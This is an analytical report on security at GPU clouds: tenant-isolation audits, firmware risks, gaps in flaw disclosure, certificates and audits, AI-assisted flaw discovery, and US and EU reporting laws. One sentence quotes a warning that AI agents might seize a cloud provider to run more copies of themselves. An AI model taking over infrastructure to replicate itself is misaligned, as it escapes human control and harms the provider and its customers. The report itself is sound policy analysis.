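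This data did not include model weights, but a competitor could still have learned a good deal from it, such as when a company started a large training run. A thief could have used the storage figures to guess where the checkpoints were. To prevent this, a provider has to give each dashboard a key that can read only one customer's data.

### Firmware and network cards

Every server contains smaller computers that customers are not supposed to access. One of them lets the provider's technicians restart and repair the server remotely, even when its main operating system is not working. The audit found that some providers had left the network for these management computers open to customers.

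Many GPU servers also have a network card, which NVIDIA calls a data processing unit, with its own processor, memory and operating system. The provider can use this card to run its firewall and keep customers separate, isolated from the server itself. Patel and colleagues found that only the most advanced clouds did this, and gave CoreWeave, Oracle, AWS, Google and Azure as examples.

By default, the card trusts the administrator of the server it sits in. That is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but on a bare-metal cloud the customer is the administrator, so the customer can access the card that is supposed to confine them. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks this access. When the testers published, they had checked only a handful of providers for this problem and had found at least one server where the access was not blocked.

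A customer who changes the software on the network card could also affect the next customer, because wiping and reinstalling the server can leave the card unchanged. Bare-metal providers therefore need to reinstall the software on both the server and the card between customers. Oracle says its network cards accept only firmware with a valid signature, which should stop a customer from leaving altered firmware behind.

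### What the audit can and cannot establish

The best evidence in the audit is the test in which the testers used one account to run code on another, because it showed the weakness directly. The provider knew about the test and later fixed the faults. The version checks are weaker evidence, because an old version may contain a known flaw that the rest of the setup makes hard to reach, and some suppliers add a fix to old software without moving to the new version.

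The article's title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, is broader than the individual cases support. The chain of faults, the monitoring key, the two networks and the open network card involve at most five of the 25 providers. The container escapes happened at "multiple" providers. The evidence for "most" is mainly slow patching, since only a handful of providers watched for new flaws automatically. Readers cannot check any of this provider by provider, because Nanos and colleagues do not name most of the companies.

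The sample is also self-selected. Providers chose to supply clusters for a rating they could use to attract customers, so a provider that knew its security was poor had good reason to stay out. The 25 in the sample are about one in eight of the 209 providers that SemiAnalysis was tracking in November 2025.

Providers may also have prepared for the audit. After SemiAnalysis sent out the criteria for its previous rating in August 2025, many providers delayed handing over their clusters. Some were repairing serious flaws they had just learned about from the rating team. If the same happened in 2026, the audited clusters were probably in better condition than the ones ordinary customers were renting. But a cluster that a provider puts together quickly for a test can also have mistakes that its normal service doesn't. The provider with the missing key said this had happened with its test cluster.

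SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies, and alarming findings attract readers. It also has unusual power over the providers, because when some were slow to respond or hostile about the problems it had found, it told their customers and investors. Patel and colleagues state that no client's payments depend on the ratings. They also report results that weaken their story. They expected to find that AI had sharply increased the number of published software flaws, but most of the statistics showed no clear change.

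SemiAnalysis says it reported every finding to the provider and that all were fixed within its 90-day deadline. It checked some of the repairs itself and relied on written confirmation for the others. The faults it found should therefore be gone, but the slow patching and weak designs that produced them may well remain at providers it did not test.

### Do newer providers do worse than hyperscale clouds?

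Other researchers have found similar failures at much larger companies. Wiz says it used flaws in container isolation to reach sensitive customer data at DigitalOcean, a general cloud provider, and Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers. It also cites similar earlier research on Azure, IBM and Alibaba Cloud. Wiz sells security products, and its owner Google competes with most of these companies, but the NVIDIA flaw shows that manufacturers take its findings seriously.

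Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. A customer who deployed a malicious model from a public library could have exposed every other model in the same project, including the added weights from fine-tuning, which Google's console did not let the customer export. In both cases, the platform gave programs wider permissions than they needed. Google has fixed both flaws. The researchers stole models only from their own test project, so the flaws are evidence of weak separation within one customer's account, not between customers.

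The technology research company Omdia (2026) audited the networking of 50 neoclouds. It found that 43 per cent were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps, more than a third minimised their liability in contracts, and one in five relied on a single company for its connection to the wider internet. These figures are consistent with providers being inexperienced, but a company may also hire specialists because it is growing fast. Omdia did not test whether one customer could reach another, and it published no comparable figures for the hyperscale clouds.

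Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said in November 2026 that he had found only one neocloud with strong enough isolation to consider for his customers' work. He added that some leading neoclouds lacked a "basic understanding" of how to separate tenants, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. Databricks has nevertheless chosen Nebius for its own AI research, after what Nebius calls a rigorous evaluation. Nebius may be the neocloud that passed, or Databricks may accept a risk with its own experiments that it would not accept with its customers' data.

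The remaining criticism is mostly opinion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote in September that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity", and warned that AI agents might take one over to run more copies of themselves. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* notes that CoreWeave and Nebius both list extensive security controls, but the lists don't show how well the controls work. In Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers*, Mark Boost, who runs the rival cloud company Civo, says that some neoclouds have plenty of money but little experience of running cloud services. He exempts CoreWeave, which he groups with the more mature hyperscale clouds.

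The table sets out the evidence that covers both kinds of provider.

| Evidence | Specialist clouds | Hyperscale and other large clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of clouds that separated customers with processors on network cards, March 2025 | CoreWeave | AWS, Google, Azure, Oracle |
| SemiAnalysis' overall rating, November 2025 | CoreWeave Platinum; Nebius, Crusoe and Fluidstack Gold; most others lower | Azure and Oracle Gold; AWS and Google Silver |
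| Version checks in the 2026 audit | One unnamed provider failed all four | Azure passed the same four, but its NVIDIA driver was too old |
| Failures of isolation that outside researchers reported | Several unnamed providers | Azure, IBM and Alibaba Cloud |

The overall ratings are a poor guide here because security is only one of ten criteria, alongside others such as price, storage and reliability. AWS and Google could separate their customers better than several specialist clouds that rank above them. The row on network cards is more relevant, and CoreWeave is the only specialist cloud among its examples. Patel and colleagues also found that many small providers lack even a basic security certificate, and say that large businesses mostly rent from hyperscale clouds because they trust them to handle security properly.

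Newer providers therefore probably do worse on average than the large clouds, mainly because many small ones lack the staff and automation that the large clouds have had for years. The best and worst specialist clouds seem to differ from each other at least as much as the two groups do. None of these studies ran the same isolation tests on a representative sample of both groups, so they don't show how much riskier a typical neocloud is.

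The risk also depends on what the customer rents. A start-up that rents a single GPU by the hour may share a server with other customers, so its main concerns are weak containers and shared control planes. The leading AI developers avoid most of those problems by renting whole bare-metal clusters, but they still depend on the provider to divide the network and storage correctly and to limit who can read the monitoring data. They are also the customers most exposed to a badly configured network card, because they have full administrator rights on servers that somebody else may have used recently.

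## What customers and governments can find out about a cloud's security

Nanos and colleagues named few of the GPU clouds they tested, so customers who read their audit still don't know which providers to avoid. Customers can compare rental prices and delivery dates in an afternoon, but finding out whether a provider has set its network keys or updated its container software is much harder. Even customers who have rented the machines can check only part of this.

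When customers cannot judge a cloud's security, its provider has less reason to spend money on it. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling, so the average quality falls.

Suppose good tenant isolation costs a provider 20 cents per GPU-hour and is worth 30 cents to a customer. If half of all providers have it and customers can't tell which half, they will pay only 15 cents extra on average. A provider with good isolation then loses 5 cents an hour, while a provider without it collects the extra 15 cents without paying for isolation. If some providers respond by dropping it and only 30 per cent still have it, customers will pay only 9 cents extra, which gives the remaining secure providers even more reason to drop it.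 If customers could verify isolation, a secure provider could charge the full 30 cents and keep 10 cents after costs.

Real markets rarely unravel this far. A provider that suffers a public breach may lose its largest customers, and some of those customers inspect the machines themselves. Providers' incentive to invest in security is probably weakest for controls whose absence nobody notices until a thief exploits it, such as a separate monitoring key for each customer.

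### From discovery to public record

Most public knowledge about software flaws comes from a system of numbered records. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker, who prepares a fix. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, then gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and publishes a short description. NVIDIA published its public bulletin on the 2025 container flaw 59 days after Wiz reported it.

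NIST, the US standards agency, adds every CVE to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It traditionally also added a severity score and a list of affected products. Scanning programs use that list to tell a company which of its machines have a known flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. Brackett's brief for the Atlantic Council counts 339,010 entries in the NVD in March 2026 and 1,551 in CISA's catalogue, or about one for every 220.

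NIST can no longer analyse every flaw it receives. CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Since April 2026 NIST has prioritised certain groups of flaws, including those in CISA's catalogue, and marked the rest "Not Scheduled". According to The Hacker News (2026), it also moved its backlog of unanalysed flaws from before March 2026 into that category, except those in CISA's catalogue.

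NIST has also stopped routinely scoring the severity of a flaw if the organisation that issued the flaw's number has already scored it. NIST (2026) says that this avoids duplicated work and that users can request a separate score by email. But when a maker issues the number for a flaw in its own product, the database may now contain only the maker's own score.

The numbering system's government funding nearly ran out in April 2025. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to use the annual defence bill to write CISA's responsibility for the system into law.

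### Where cloud flaws drop out

The CVE system works best for software that customers install and update themselves, because they learn from a public CVE number that they need to act. A cloud provider can often fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Customers then have nothing to install, so the provider has no practical need to publish anything.

Brackett says that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws of this kind. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVEs for critical flaws in their cloud services, but each company decides which of its flaws are critical. CISA's catalogue accepts only flaws that have a CVE. Attackers could therefore use a cloud flaw to copy customers' files, and the provider could repair it, without the flaw appearing in the CVE list or CISA's catalogue.

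Customers need to hear about a flaw even after the provider has repaired it. A customer who knows that a storage flaw was open for three weeks can search its logs for those weeks and replace its passwords and keys, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved both kinds of software. Companies can install Artifactory themselves, and one of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in it has a CVE number, according to Nanos and colleagues. Hugging Face's dataset processor is part of its own online service, and the public knows about its flaws mainly because the company chose to publish them.

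Brackett argues that without a legal duty, a company can refuse to acknowledge an incident or avoid telling its customers clearly what happened. She cites Oracle's communications about a 2025 incident as an example.

Even if every software flaw were disclosed, customers and governments would still miss many of a cloud's security problems. A CVE describes a fault in a product, but most of the failures in the SemiAnalysis audit were mistakes in how one provider had set up its cloud. A missing network key or a monitoring key with too many permissions would never receive a CVE number. Even when a flaw has a number, the CVE record doesn't show which clouds have installed the fix.

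Nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in others. The Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database, which Wiz supports, collects flaws that are already public. The industry group ONUG has proposed a common format for security notices. Both are useful, but neither can make a provider take part. The number of published flaws is a poor way to compare providers, because a company that looks hard for its own flaws and discloses them will have a longer list.

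### Certificates and ratings

Many providers offer certificates as evidence of good security. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls meet a set of general criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers several months and includes tests of whether the controls worked. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks, within a scope the company chooses.

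These audits show a buyer that an outsider has checked the provider's procedures, such as how it removes the access of staff who leave. Neither standard requires the auditor to rent two accounts and try to get from one into the other, as the SemiAnalysis testers did. The full SOC 2 report is more informative than the badge on a provider's website because it lists the exceptions the auditor found. Providers usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

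Published ratings can come closer to the security a customer will get, because the reviewers test real machines. But the results apply only to those machines on the day of the test. Nanos and colleagues got very different security results from two environments at Azure, so even an accurate rating of a large company can mislead a customer who rents a service the reviewers didn't test.

SemiAnalysis also offers a free program that customers can run on their rented machines. In a few minutes it compares the installed software with a list of minimum safe versions, which SemiAnalysis updates daily. The program can inspect only what the customer can access, so it cannot show who on the provider's staff can read the customer's files or whether the storage system keeps customers' data separate.

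### Bounties and advance notice

A bug bounty pays outside researchers who find flaws and report them responsibly. Google's cloud programme paid $3,574,399 in a year, according to Brackett. Nanos and colleagues report that Google and Azure offer six-figure top rewards, and they criticise AWS and Oracle for paying less. Together is the only neocloud they know of that runs a paid programme. The other neoclouds offer, at best, a contact address for researchers.

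A bounty gives skilled outsiders permission and a financial reason to look for flaws, but a buyer can learn little from it about how many remain. Google's total could reflect many flaws, generous payments or both, and providers have no duty to publish what researchers found.

A programme's rules can also discourage the people it is meant to attract. Nanos and colleagues describe a researcher who showed that an attacker could run commands on AMD systems. AMD retroactively changed its rules to exclude his type of attack, then refused him $10,000. It also imposed a 124-day embargo instead of the usual 90 days.

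NVIDIA tells companies enrolled in its advance-notice programme about flaws before publishing them, so they can prepare their fixes. A buyer can ask whether a provider is enrolled. An enrolled provider can update its machines on the day a flaw becomes public, but the buyer still has to check that it does.

### Audits written into the contract

A contract can give the customer the right to send its own auditors. They can visit the data centre, read the configuration and use two accounts to test whether customers are isolated from each other, so they can learn much more than they could from a certificate. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European banks' contracts for critical services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. No similar law covers AI developers, so they depend on their bargaining power to get these rights.

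Large customers can also afford a security audit more easily. At October's H100 price of $2.74 an hour, a start-up that rents 64 GPUs for six months pays about $768,000, so a $100,000 audit would add 13 per cent to its bill. A developer that rents 10,000 of the same GPUs for a year pays about $240 million, and the same audit would add 0.04 per cent.

Small customers could share the cost of an audit, as the EU's rules allow banks to do. This would also reduce the number of inspections, and with it the security risk from visitors who have access to a provider's systems. But customers with different services or configurations would still have to check that the shared audit covered theirs.

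An audit describes the provider at one point in time, and the findings normally stay private. If one customer discovers a serious weakness and rents elsewhere, the next customer may know nothing about it.

### Whether AI has sped up the discovery of flaws

These checks become more urgent if AI is helping people find flaws faster, as Brackett writes that it is. She cites a Google AI agent that found 20 flaws in popular open-source software without human help, and a collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla that found 22 in the Firefox browser. She also mentions a Wiz hacking competition that turned up more than 11, but she does not credit AI with finding them.

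These cases show that AI can find real flaws. They provide little evidence about the overall pace of discovery, because 42 flaws are very few compared with the 339,010 in the NVD. The large rise in CVE submissions isn't good evidence either, since much of it came before AI agents could do this work reliably.

Nanos and colleagues counted CVEs per quarter for software that GPU clouds rely on, including NVIDIA's driver, Kubernetes and Docker, and found no clear increase. The Linux kernel was on course to have more CVEs in August 2026 than in any other month since its developers began issuing their own, but its June count was close to the median.

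They did find some exceptions:

- Companies in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws, reported significantly more CVEs than a comparison group.
- The number of CVEs in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software rose sharply.
- Google's Chrome team reported a steep rise in the number of bugs it fixed, and described one flaw that had been in the browser for 13 years.

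Each of these has another possible explanation. Glasswing members gain good publicity from reporting many fixes. AI software is changing quickly and has many more users than before, so it would probably have more known flaws even without AI researchers. Nanos and colleagues ran many tests, so a few would look significant by chance.

Their negative results also have limits. A program that normally gets about ten CVEs a quarter will often get three more or three fewer by chance, so an increase to 13 because of AI would be hard to detect in a single quarter. Reviewers who are flooded with reports may also take longer to publish, so the totals could lag behind what researchers have already found. Brackett notes that many AI-generated reports are poor and take developers a lot of time to assess.

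Meserole (2026) runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. He told Congress in June that the newest models' hacking skills continued a trend of about two years and were not a sudden jump (*The AI Security Landscape*). An AI agent found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, and Berkeley researchers used AI models to find 15 unknown flaws in 2025, shortly before Google's 20. Skill could improve steadily while totals stay flat if few people are using the models this way yet, or if the results have not reached the public record.

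The evidence suggests that AI can find more flaws than before, and that published flaws have increased at some organisations that use AI heavily. It does not yet show that flaws in general are becoming public much faster.

AI may also be changing disclosure, because several people using the same new model may find the same flaw in the same week. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says that flaws found this way are "pretty much by definition not secret". If so, a long embargo mainly lets a provider keep to its own timetable, and early notice from NVIDIA is less useful than it used to be.

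### What US law requires

US federal law still lets cloud companies decide most of what they say about their security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share details of attacks with the government and with each other, but doesn't require them to share anything.

Even this protection is temporary. The law has lapsed twice since September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 extended it again, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the information-sharing law through 2035. In the Senate, a July motion to begin debate on the defence bill received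 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed.

Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, is another obstacle. He wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). After the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain. The law will lapse for a third time without another extension.

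That would also affect Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, which the White House launched in July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it. It is meant to help companies and agencies check reported flaws, avoid duplicating each other's work and agree on what to fix first. Trade associations told Congress that the programme depends on the protections in the 2015 law. Participation is voluntary (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*), and the White House declined to name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*), so a customer cannot look up whether its cloud provider takes part.

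A stricter rule is pending under a 2022 US law that will make companies in 16 critical sectors report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The agency missed its September target for publishing the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added more detail about attackers' methods to its existing form. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

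Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the rule will probably cover the large cloud providers. It generally exempts small businesses, which may include some of the newer GPU clouds. The reports go to the government and are exempt from public-records requests, so customers will not be able to use them to compare providers.

A White House AI task force discussed a reporting standard for AI developers on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, the agency that normally works with infrastructure companies on security, has been absent from public discussion of the task force.

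### Laws for model developers

Laws in California, New York and the EU on the most capable AI models put the duties on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights, though they can leave out details that would endanger security. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer could have its weights stolen by a commercial rival and not have to report it under this law.

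New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU goes further on theft. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside hackers who don't work for a state. The code's measures include a register of every place that holds the weights. A developer that learns its weights have been stolen has five days to send a first report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

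None of these laws regulates a cloud company merely for storing somebody else's weights. A developer under the EU code still has to protect its weights on rented machines, so it has reason to demand security and timely warnings in its contracts.

The EU's NIS2 Directive regulates cloud and data centre companies directly. They must give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. They must also tell customers, where appropriate, about incidents likely to disrupt the service. A thief could copy a model's weights without disrupting the service, so customers might not hear about the incident that matters most to an AI developer.

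| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Cloud provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US information-sharing law | Runs to 11 December | Protects voluntary sharing | Protects voluntary sharing |
| US incident-reporting rule | Final rule not yet in force | Probably covered unless small | May be covered as an information technology company |
| California SB 53 | In force | Covered only if it also develops frontier models | Covered if large |
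| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Covered only if it also develops frontier models | Covered if large |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Affected through its contracts with developers | Covered for the most capable models |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force through national laws | Covered | Covered only if it also operates in a listed sector |

### Brackett's recommendations and the objections

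Brackett wants the US government to collect and publish much more data about cloud flaws, including weaknesses that several providers share and common configuration mistakes. She would give the job to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director so that CISA can focus on protecting government and critical infrastructure.

One objection is that NIST already receives more reports than it can analyse, and thousands of cloud flaws that need no action from customers would add to its backlog. Another is that attackers also read disclosures, so publishing a flaw that one cloud has repaired could expose another cloud that still has it. Both problems seem manageable if providers report privately first and the government publishes a short record once other clouds have checked their systems. The record would need to include what data was exposed and for how long, because those are the facts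 a customer can act on.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. The Department of Homeland Security has created a new council for sharing threat information, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that it lacks its predecessor's liability protection. Companies may therefore say less in its meetings. This concern supports Brackett's call to renew the 2015 law permanently.

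Her proposal for an AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) is more contested. The Trump administration first suggested one in July 2025. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said only that policy discussions were continuing, with no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CyberScoop reports that he wanted to avoid a government body parallel to industry efforts.

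IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that existing organisations can share this information without a new centre. Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, agrees that building on existing relationships would be faster. Their point about speed is reasonable, but a new centre might compete with both IT-ISAC, the technology industry's current centre, and the Forum. The Forum's own channel also excludes some cloud providers. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it includes the owners of the three largest clouds but no neocloud.

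Brackett also wants Congress to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. Its best-known case was a 2023 break-in at Microsoft's online email service. The board found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate statement about the cause uncorrected for months, and that the State Department had detected the intrusion with the help of logs it paid extra for. Customers could not have found out for themselves that Microsoft's statement was wrong, and those without the extra logs might have missed the intrusion.

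The original board depended on companies' cooperation, so Brackett proposes giving its successor the power to demand documents. That power could make companies more guarded with investigators, but a board that relies on voluntary cooperation would miss companies with something embarrassing to hide, because they are the least likely to cooperate.

Others want the government to go further and declare AI a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for this in August. The group wants the sector to include model weights, data centres and the platforms that run models, with CISA in charge. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects agencies to fight over who leads it. The designation would give companies access to federal help, often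 free, such as threat intelligence and incident response, but it would not by itself require cloud providers to tell their customers anything.
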